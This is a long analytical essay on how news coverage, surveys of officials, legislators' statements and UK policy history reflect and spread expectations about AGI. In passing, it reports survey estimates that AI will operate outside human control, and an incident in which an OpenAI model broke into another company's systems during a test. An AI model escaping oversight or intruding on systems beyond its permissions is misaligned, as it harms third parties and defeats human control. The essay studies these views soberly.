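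The main finding is that enthusiasts and catastrophists have much in common. Both compare AI with human minds and talk about what it will do to "humanity", although some groups stand to lose far more than others. Both tend to describe AI as acting by itself, which draws attention away from the people who build it, and both present the future as a single path along which everyone is moving quickly. They differ most on economics, where enthusiasts want free competition and catastrophists want rules aimed mainly at existential threats.

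Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude that these commentators have made AI a political issue while leaving little room for political disagreement. Presenting AI as an emergency for all of humanity makes it seem that there are no opposing interests to represent and no time to debate, and technology companies then look like the obvious choice to take charge.

The point about "humanity" is good and applies to the extinction statement of May 2023. The point about urgency is less convincing. The open letter calling for a pause was as urgent as any text in the study, and its signatories asked governments to overrule the companies. Urgent warnings can also start a political argument that wouldn't otherwise happen.

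The study also argues, largely from the weaknesses of GPT-4 and similar models, that confident timelines lack a solid technical basis. Later systems have made much of that evidence outdated. The political analysis has held up better, but it covers a hand-picked set of texts and includes no data on what journalists or officials took from them.

### Why newsrooms run these stories

Reporters depend on companies partly because most of the people who know the newest systems work there. J. Scott Brennen, lead author of the 2018 British study, also pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. The label given to a technology also seems to affect whom reporters quote. According to *AI hype in journalism*, which introduces a 2026 special issue of *Digital Journalism*, reporters covering "automation" used to quote government officials and administrators but turned to technology executives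 once the subject became "AI".

Reporters who depend on companies for quotes can still be critical. In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake were mainly negative, because the journalists added their own objections. The figure was 38% at The New York Times and 7% at The Wall Street Journal.

Company announcements also suit newsrooms because they come with a date, a spokesperson and something to photograph. An algorithm that has been turning down loan applicants for years has none of these until somebody investigates. The two open letters of 2023 had the same advantage as company announcements. Briefly's *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI* imagines an executive on stage, in front of benchmark scores, declaring that the company has built AGI. Editors would have perhaps an hour to decide how to report it, and even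 a sceptical headline would probably have to contain the claim.

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the science journalist Matthew Hutson says people are naturally more inclined to engage with threatening news. Nick Diakopoulos, one of the three researchers behind the large counts, complains in the same article of the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. But in his own data, existential risk appeared in only 7% of articles about AI's harms, so the appeal of frightening stories may have more effect on which ones people share and remember than on how many appear in newspapers.

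Reporters can usually attribute forecasts to others, but Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, made his own in a March 2025 column headlined "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." He wrote that one or more companies would probably claim in 2026 or 2027, and possibly sooner, that they had created AGI. Although this was a forecast about claims, he added that disputes over the definition of AGI would hardly matter, because people really were losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence.

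Roose gave three reasons: the people closest to the technology were alarmed, the models kept improving, and preparing too much would do less harm than preparing too little. He acknowledged that AI executives profit from exaggeration and might not be reliable, but said that independent experts were saying similar things. He named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden administration's leading adviser on AI.

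This is probably the best defence of such coverage, and it's fairly good. Hinton and Bengio don't need to flatter AI companies, and anyone could check that the models were improving. The argument about preparation also works for readers who think AGI is unlikely. Buchanan's support is harder to assess, because an official's view may rest partly on briefings from the same companies. A civil servant who then reads the column may count Roose as another independent source, much as an outsider can overestimate the evidence behind a cascade.

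A more modest defence is that the beliefs of people spending huge sums on a technology are news whether or not they are correct. This justifies reporting that a chief executive expects AGI by 2030, but not leaving out what the executive stands to gain or failing to ask anyone who disagrees. Magalhães makes a similar complaint about coverage of AI's inevitability. He accepts that companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist.

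### What the headlines did to readers

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the common charge that talk of an AI apocalypse makes people care less about harms that AI is already causing. Their three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

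Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about AI's immediate harms to society, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

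Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average change among people who read the existential-risk headlines, compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as clear evidence of an effect.

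| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
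| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They didn't generally make immediate harms seem less serious, and in the February experiment they made AI seem more capable of causing those harms too. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

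The May result for impact is the exception, and it's what the distraction argument would predict. It didn't recur in June, when the uncertainty around the estimate makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the May and June estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. This might be because half the May participants were British, or because each of them rated only one statement about each kind of risk, while the June participants rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi describe the effects on immediate harms as mixed and say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

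A bigger problem is that ratings can't show whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms, because participants don't have to choose between risks. Someone can rate both extinction and biased algorithms nine out of ten and still read only about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, which would be a tougher test, but their main reported results are the ratings.

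Many people in the control group had presumably heard warnings about extinction during 2023, before the experiment began, so the results show the immediate effect of five more headlines. A year of such headlines could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them. The reported results also don't show whether the headlines made participants think AGI was any nearer.

Unlike survey participants, an editor has to drop one story to run another, and an official has to decide which risk goes at the top of a two-page briefing. An experiment could give editors ten story ideas and space for four, with an extinction story on half of the lists. If the extinction story regularly replaced one about existing harms, that would be evidence of crowding out, even if readers' concern never changed. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make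 people less alert to current ones.

### Attention, space and time

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The dispute continues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sets Hoes and Gilardi's results against the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both can be right, because Hoes and Gilardi's experiments concern individual readers, while the visibility gap concerns institutions.

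The public seems to pay less attention to extinction than to more everyday concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They want the public to demand regulation of AI, so they have a practical reason to get this right.

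Newspapers have limited space, but they can give more of it to AI. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in one year, 50 of them on existing harms, and 400 the next year, 160 of them on existing harms. The share on existing harms has dropped from 50% to 40%, but readers now see more than three times as many such stories. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT drove the growth in both investment and worry about existential risk. If so, the extra attention to extinction needn't have displaced attention to anything else.

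The global count by Allaham and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how much coverage of existential risk directly displaced coverage of harms to society. Those harms appeared in 51% of the sample, and would have appeared in about 58% if every article that mentioned existential risk had been replaced by one about them. This estimate gives every article equal weight, but a front-page story about extinction could influence a minister more than a hundred short items about biased software. None of the studies here measured how prominent the articles were.

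Parliamentary time is hard to expand because a committee has a fixed number of sessions and a small staff. An afternoon on superintelligence therefore often takes time from subjects such as facial recognition, though it could also be an extra session that the committee would not have held without the alarm. Spending time on extinction doesn't necessarily make members more worried about it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and decided that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee still said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

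## Surveys of officials and counts of legislators' statements

The simplest way to find out what officials believe is to ask them, because what they read in the news is weak evidence of their views. Most surveys that include officials are about AI in general. The clearest exception is an American survey from September 2026, in which national security specialists said when they expected AGI.

### When national security specialists expect AGI

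The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence. IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). It found people through its professional contacts, asked them to suggest others, and offered each respondent $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview rather than online.

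Eighty-seven percent of respondents worked for the US government or had done so, typically for about ten years, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department and 17% in or for Congress.

The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". This is closer to the Hendrycks definition than to the one in OpenAI's charter, since it doesn't mention paid work. It doesn't specify whether "human-level" means the level of a typical adult or a leading specialist.

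Respondents gave the dates by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The 50% date was 2032 or earlier for 63% of them, and 2035 or earlier for 80%. The median 50% date was 2032, and the median 90% date was 2040. The median date for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents said that step would never happen. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 10% date later than their 50% date, so some of these forecasts were probably quick guesses.

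The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, but few answers were close to that figure. Responses clustered at both ends of the scale, and the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%.

IST also asked about the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050. About a quarter of respondents put it at 10% or more. In a separate question, IST asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent said less than 1%, 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a limit.

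The survey's most striking result is that 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept, but only 56 people gave a definite answer to both of these questions. The published percentages imply that about 25 of them placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. Some of the nine may have put the risk below their limit, because the ranges are wide. A person who estimates a 1% risk and would tolerate 4% could choose the same range for both answers. Without the nine, the figure is 45%, yet a heading in the appendix says that "most experts" place the risk above their own threshold.

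The group was divided on policy despite expecting AGI soon. Some 38% wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. When they ranked threats to national security, 72% put adversaries' misuse of AI in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding control to AI systems. Many of these officials evidently expect AGI within a decade but worry more about China or terrorists than about AI systems themselves.

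### Complaints about colleagues and about companies

In response to one open question, respondents named what they considered the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. The question's wording presupposed that there was a gap.

Many respondents said their colleagues were too slow. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another complained that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". Jasmine Sun listed "Feel the AGI" among the mantras of San Francisco, so the phrase has spread beyond the city. The respondent had little chance of impressing anyone in a confidential survey, which suggests that the phrase has become part of their ordinary vocabulary.

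Others blamed the industry. One described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another said companies claim everything is possible while their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". A few rejected AGI as a basis for policy, and one predicted that companies would keep manipulating its definition to attract investment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe "near-universal agreement" that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI. They also report respondents who thought that leaders overestimate what current systems can do. Both can be true, since someone can overrate current systems while underestimating how quickly they will improve. Language models helped identify these themes before the researchers read the full answers. The report gives no counts for most of the themes, so it's impossible to say how many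 respondents held each view.

The complaints about industry are useful evidence for the promotion explanation because they come from inside government. Several respondents said that officials lack the expertise to check what companies tell them. If so, some of the short timelines in the same survey may rest on company claims that respondents couldn't check. Respondents were mostly describing other people, though, and few people believe that marketing has misled them.

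### Who didn't answer

Of the survey's 111 respondents, 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Because at most eight had never worked on the subject, the survey provides some evidence about officials who specialise in AI but almost none about the much larger number who don't.

A larger sample doesn't correct for differences in who chooses to reply. If people who take AGI seriously are twice as likely to reply as others, they will be overrepresented among 10,000 respondents just as they are among 111. IST's foreword suggests that the sample's size was meant to keep it from leaning too far in either direction, but IST acknowledges in the methods chapter that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

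Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all 111 people answered the question about AGI. Then 63% of them is 70 people. The other 239 people whom IST invited have views too, and the result for all 350 depends on what those views are:

| Share of the other 239 who expect AGI by 2032 | Share of all 350 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 44% | 50% |
| 63% | 63% |
| 100% | 88% |

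The extremes are very unlikely. But people who expect AGI by 2032 would not be a majority if fewer than 44% of those who didn't answer expect it, which is quite possible. Busy people ignore surveys for many reasons, and someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has an extra reason to ignore one that takes up to 50 minutes.

Even the 350 were IST's contacts, or contacts of contacts. If a tenth of a department's staff worked on AI and answered as IST's respondents did, and 30% of their colleagues expected AGI by 2032, the figure for the whole department would be 33%. The 30% is hypothetical because the survey provides no figure for those colleagues.

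The bias probably makes government officials as a whole appear to expect AGI sooner, and worry about it more, than they do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that, among AI experts at least, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much answers can depend on who is surveyed. It compares three groups' responses to the extinction statement of May 2023. In a national poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the statement, as did about 40% in a survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Among 89 people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards.

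The event raised the share who strongly agreed from 73% to 85%, but raised overall agreement by only 3 points. The gap between attendees and the undergraduates in the other survey was 53 points, so agreement varied far more with who was asked than with what they heard at the event.

### How the results changed in the retelling

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) changed some of the figures in the institute's report within a week of the report's publication. The report gave a median estimate of a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control, but the press release said that "33% expected that scenario", which confuses a median probability with a share of people. The share who thought the scenario more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half, so the press release's figure may be close by luck. The press release also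 describes the scenario as a loss of control with "no way to regain it", a much more serious event than the one in the report's summary.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the report's launch. The lead author said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median respondent thought this about half as likely as the alternative. An adviser on biological risks said 70% believed AI already makes biological weapons easier to develop. In the report, however, only 33% said it already does, and another 37% said it will within two or three years.

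These are ordinary slips by people speaking at an event, and anyone can check them against the report, though few readers will. Other officials may also treat a survey of what officials expect as a reason to change their own view. In the cascade model, a result like "most national security experts expect AGI by 2032" would strongly influence someone who had only one afternoon's experience of the technology. That person would need to know that the experts came from one network, that nearly all of them worked on AI, and that many may have relied on the same companies' demonstrations.

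### Surveys that ask about something else

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank with several thousand members, opened a survey on the same day as IST. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses by June 16, 2026, of which 237 were complete. CFR recruited respondents by emailing its members and a network of partner institutes abroad.

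The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asks about "frontier AI capabilities" in 2035, meaning whatever is then the leading edge, but not about AGI or when it might arrive. It also states that "By 2035, the frontier will have advanced considerably", so anybody who expected progress to stall had to set that view aside before answering. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could give the same answers as someone who considers it impossible.

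Respondents split over how many actors will be able to build the most advanced systems, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting dozens. The result depended on respondents' ages. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected just a few actors, compared with about 57% of people aged 35 to 64. A younger panel would have produced a majority expecting only a few.

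Respondents agreed far more about government. Over 80% expected international rules on AI to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% expected national institutions to have kept pace. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) puts these results under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", although the question was about 2035. Only 12% of those who named their sector, fewer than 30 people, worked for a national government. CFR's results are therefore mostly the opinions of people who advise officials, do business with them or used to be officials.

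The best evidence of a change over time comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, towns and cities, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Both surveys used the same questions, and ChatGPT came out between them. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%.

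Changes of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. They could partly reflect who chose to answer, since worried officials may have been keener to reply in 2023. But some of the shift was surely real. If the first survey was accurate and opinion had stayed at 35%, worried officials would have had to be more than twice as likely as others to answer the second survey.

The result fits more than one explanation. By the second survey, local officials had seen both ChatGPT and months of publicity about it, including the pause letter, and Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. The worries they recorded don't require AGI either. Of the officials, 83% expected more surveillance over the next few decades and 69% expected more misinformation, and ordinary software can cause both. Many of the worried officials also doubted their own understanding of AI, since 52% felt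 too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

British MPs were more optimistic at about the same time. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023, a sample representative of the House of Commons. Of these, 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The survey covered jobs, fairness, the speed of development and particular uses of AI. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, but discomfort with content such as fake photographs does not imply an opinion on AGI.

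Two American surveys are repeated with the same kinds of people. One of them, the Penta Group's survey of federal policymakers, includes people in the agencies, whom other surveys often miss. According to Axios, six in ten of the policymakers use AI at least once a day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. This gives the evidence explanation some support, since most of these officials can now see what a model can do without a company demonstration. The published findings don't cover what the officials conclude from using it.

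The other survey covers senior congressional staff. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) asked 85 of them whether Congress would override state AI rules in 2026, and 25% thought it likely. The following April, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Both results are forecasts about Congress, and staff who expect AGI within a year might well give the same answers as staff who have never thought about it.

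| Survey | Who answered | What the questions were about | Typical result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security specialists, 2026 | "AGI-like" systems | 63% expect them by 2032 |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 CFR members and contacts, 2026 | "Frontier AI capabilities" in 2035 | 54% expect dozens of actors to have them |
| Hatz and colleagues | 504 local US officials, 2023 | "AI" up to 2100 | 55% expect a negative effect |
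| Appraise | 108 British MPs, 2023 | "AI" and its present uses | 44% feel optimistic |
| Penta Group | 2,060 US federal policymakers and staff, 2026 | Their own use of AI | 27% say it informs their views |
| Punchbowl News | 85 senior congressional staff, 2025 | Whether AI bills will pass | 25% expect Congress to override state rules |

Only the first row concerns when officials expect AGI. Newspapers could report all six rows as evidence that officials are "taking AI seriously", which would be loosely correct.

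The surveys differ in both wording and respondents, so comparing them can't show how much the term "AGI" itself affects the answers. Sarma and colleagues report that wording substantially affects AI researchers' answers. Researchers could easily test this with officials by asking half the respondents in one survey when they expect "AGI" and the other half when they expect AI that can do most office jobs as well as the people now doing them. If the second group gave much later dates, some officials in the first group would be answering without having thought through what "AGI" implies.

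### Counting legislators' statements

Politicians rarely have 50 minutes for a questionnaire, but their public statements can be studied instead. For the LessWrong post scoring members of Congress on how "AGI-pilled" they are, its author, who posts as zroe1, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they saw AI as a contest with China. The exercise cost about $300.

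The author concludes that "roughly 20" members take AGI seriously and lists 21, about 4% of Congress. For 151 members, Claude found no substantial quotes about AI. The 4% is far below the 63% in IST's survey, mostly because IST asked specialists a direct question, while this count depended on politicians choosing to raise the subject in public.

The list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. The author describes seven of the 21 as showing little or no concern about safety, mostly because they are preoccupied with beating China. Six of those seven are Republicans. The two parties seem about equally ready to believe that AGI is coming, but they draw different conclusions.

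Three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks in physics research in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. The post puts this under the heading "Those who know the technology fear it", which would favour the evidence explanation. But looking up the degrees of members already chosen for being worried can't establish the heading's claim. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, is not among the 21.

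The list also allows a rough check on the influence of fellowships. Press reports named five senators as hosts of fellows, and two of them, Mike Rounds and Richard Blumenthal, are on the list. That share is far above 4%, but four of the five were already prominent in AI policy and would have had more to say about AGI than most senators anyway.

The author acknowledges that the scores are noisy. Language models rate text on a scale inconsistently, and no panel of human readers scored the same statements for comparison. Small errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. Of the 384 members with usable quotes, perhaps 360 don't take AGI seriously. If the method wrongly flagged 3% of them, it would add 11 names, half the length of the list. The author checked the quotes printed in the post and some of the scores, which should have removed the worst mistakes, but one member is still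 listed on the basis of "very limited public statements".

The count can also be too low, because a web search can miss a remark on local radio, and a member with no quotes may have firm views that no one has asked about. It also came before September 2026, when dozens of members demanded urgent action on AI.

### What a statement shows

A commenter on the post, who had recently started working in politics, warned that members' public statements are distinct from their beliefs and recommended comparing the statements with their votes. A member can voice concern about a danger and still find fault with every bill that addresses it.

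Public statements often have more than one author. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in which Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech. Fairfax may believe everything he said, but if a model scored ten speeches prepared with the same campaign's help, the resulting count of ten believers would partly reflect how much work the campaign could do.

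The same problem is more acute with ministers' statements. In December 2025 Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Five weeks later Kanishka Narayan, another minister in the same department, gave the Commons almost the same sentence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The sentence is a departmental line, so it is good evidence of the British government's position but almost none of either minister's own views.

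Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Signing takes a few seconds, and a lawmaker who thinks superintelligence is 50 years away could honestly sign. Fortune treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing and says it could be as little as three years away, but some signatories may not have endorsed that date.

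Listeners also take remarks to be about AGI when they need not be. Transformer cited a statement by Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi as evidence that Washington was waking up to AGI. He had said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe", which someone who thought AGI impossible could say about a chatbot. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (April 2026), from Representative Min's office, described a House roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential". The worries raised there included federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and AI systems making pornographic images of real people.

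A count of statements can therefore be too high or too low. Campaigns, party lines and listeners who interpret remarks generously inflate it, while caution and lack of interest reduce it. Secret ballots would help, but legislatures don't hold them on what members expect from technology.

### Following the same officials

Showing that an expectation has spread requires measuring it at least twice, preferably in the same people. None of these surveys reports what the same officials thought about AGI on two dates. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI in general, and they compare the percentages in their two surveys rather than each official's earlier and later answers. Penta and Punchbowl News repeat their surveys, but their published AI questions are about use and legislation. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) reviews a year in which senior congressional staff answered five rounds of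 questions on topics including tariffs and the New Jersey governor's race, and none of its findings concerns AGI.

Because offices change hands, it matters whether repeated surveys question the same people. If the share of holders of 100 policy posts who expect AGI within ten years rises from 40% to 60%, 20 sceptics may have changed their minds. It is also possible that nobody did, and that 25 sceptics and five believers left and were replaced by 25 believers and five sceptics. Two polls that didn't track individuals would give identical results in both cases, though changed minds would suggest evidence or persuasion, and turnover would suggest recruitment.

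According to IST's report on its survey, several respondents said their forecasts had shortened in recent months. IST wrote "many" instead of "several" in its press release. This is weak evidence of change, because people are not very good at remembering what they used to think. But IST describes the survey as a baseline and could survey the same 111 people again. Paying each of them another $150 would cost less than $17,000.

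IST stopped collecting answers on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. A second round could show whether the dates and probabilities officials give changed after that incident and the others that followed over the summer. It would also need a comparison group of officials who don't work on AI, since the expectation would have to spread to them.

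For legislators, the first measurement can be made now, because their statements are already dated. Someone could collect everything members of Congress have said about AI since 2022, remove the names and dates, and have one model score all of it in random order for mentions of AGI. Using the same model throughout is essential, because switching models could create a false trend. The results should be reported as a share of each member's remarks on AI, since a member who talks about AI ten times as often will mention AGI more often by chance. With names and dates restored, the scores would show which members started talking about AGI after a new model came out, which started after hiring a fellow, and which started only after the rest of their committee had.

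## Case histories from London and Brussels

Surveys and counts of statements can show what officials expect, but rarely where the expectation came from. A case history starts with one decision and traces the idea behind it back through dated documents such as essays, diaries, drafts and speeches, a method political scientists call *process tracing*. At each step the historian has to ask whether the decision would probably have happened anyway.

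Some documents are much stronger evidence than others. A historian might think it equally likely that company leaders did or didn't persuade a minister that AGI was near, then find a meeting with them in the minister's diary. Ministers meet company leaders all the time, so this is weak evidence. If, to use invented numbers, such meetings appear in 90% of cases with persuasion and 70% of cases without it, finding one raises the probability of persuasion from 50% to just 56%. A briefing note that repeats a chief executive's forecast is far better evidence. If such notes appear in 40% of cases with persuasion and 2% of cases without it, finding one raises the probability from 50% to 95%. Not finding one lowers it only to 38%, because most cases of persuasion leave no such note.

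An account with many steps is also less likely to be true than it sounds. If each of four steps has an independent 80% chance of being real, the chance that all four are real is only 41%. The evidence from London is mostly meetings and dates, while Brussels has released something close to the briefing note.

### "God-like AI" and a taskforce

In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, calling for a slower race to AGI. Hogarth wrote that "God-like AI" could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, according to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). He wanted legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath. He also proposed an international agency for AGI research, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, according to a column reposted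 by Today in the Markets. The essay was briefly the most-read story on the newspaper's website, according to a report relayed in a LessWrong post, *Financial Times* (2023).

The British government had been taking a different approach. In March it had said it would split responsibility for AI among existing regulators, according to Rappler. Ministers had also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. When they gave it £100 million in late April, they talked mainly about public services, growth and keeping Britain competitive.

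On May 24 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. They discussed "joint action" and issued a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), in which Sunak called AI "the defining technology of our time". Rappler's report lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", but not who raised them.

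On June 18 the government named Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. The dates don't support the idea that the essay changed the government's thinking on AI. The taskforce was older than the essay, and Sunak had already announced an international summit on AI safety on June 7. The essay could have influenced the choice of chair, and through Hogarth the direction of the taskforce, which moved from helping Britain build and adopt AI towards research on its dangers. Even this is uncertain, because an investor who knew the industry so well would have been on many shortlists anyway. The names of the other candidates and the date when officials first approached Hogarth would help show whether the essay mattered.

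The appointment is better evidence that taking AGI seriously had become less damaging to a person's reputation. Around 2012, researchers who took it seriously tended to hide it. In 2023, a man received a government post about two months after warning of human extinction in a national newspaper.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems in controlling them. The declaration referred to "frontier AI" rather than AGI, so governments could sign it without taking a position on when AGI would arrive.

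Sunak was more explicit in a speech the week before. He said humanity could lose control of AI completely, but called this an unlikely and extreme case that people needn't lose sleep over yet.

He also had a reason to hold the summit that didn't depend on believing any of this. In June he had told a technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. I think prestige explains fairly well why Britain hosted the summit, but not why it chose the subject, since a summit on AI in medicine could have drawn just as much attention. ChatGPT and that spring's open letters better explain the subject.

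### Evidence from inside the government

At the summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Hogarth reported that October that the responsible department had employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. The institute later hired many more, often from AI companies and universities.

The institute's researchers get access to a model, sometimes before its release, and give it tasks of their own choosing, such as breaking into a practice computer network or troubleshooting a biology experiment. They then give similar tasks to later models and to rival companies' models to measure trends. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

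Unlike a company demonstration, this let civil servants find out what a model failed at, whether a competitor's did better and how quickly the results were changing. They could also put questions to a colleague with nothing to sell. If officials' expectations rose because of evidence, this is one of the most likely ways it happened.

The institute isn't fully independent of the industry, though. Companies give it access voluntarily and decide how much of their internal research it sees. Many of its staff previously worked at those companies or in the AI safety community, so an official who consults the institute may be hearing from some of the same circle. Its tests also measure particular skills, and it takes a good deal of judgement to infer a date for AGI, or a probability of losing control, from a score on cybersecurity tasks.

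On February 14, 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department emphasised weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and linked security to economic growth. Three days earlier Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and the new name suited a government that wanted investment and good relations with President Trump.

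The institute's researchers continued to study loss of control under the new name. London was still interested in the subject in 2026, although the name had suggested in 2025 that its interest was fading.

### Burnham's warning

In early July 2026, Andy Burnham was about to become prime minister and had said very little about AI. Naughton (2026) wrote in a newspaper column, *The six principles of AI*, that if Burnham had thought much about it, he had been "keeping it to himself".

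By September Burnham was telling the United Nations that Britain should be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports his argument that Britain was uniquely placed for this because of its ties with America, the EU, China, India and Brazil. This was largely a case for British influence. The next month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) similarly described the institute as a way for Britain to keep in touch with the two countries that lead in AI.

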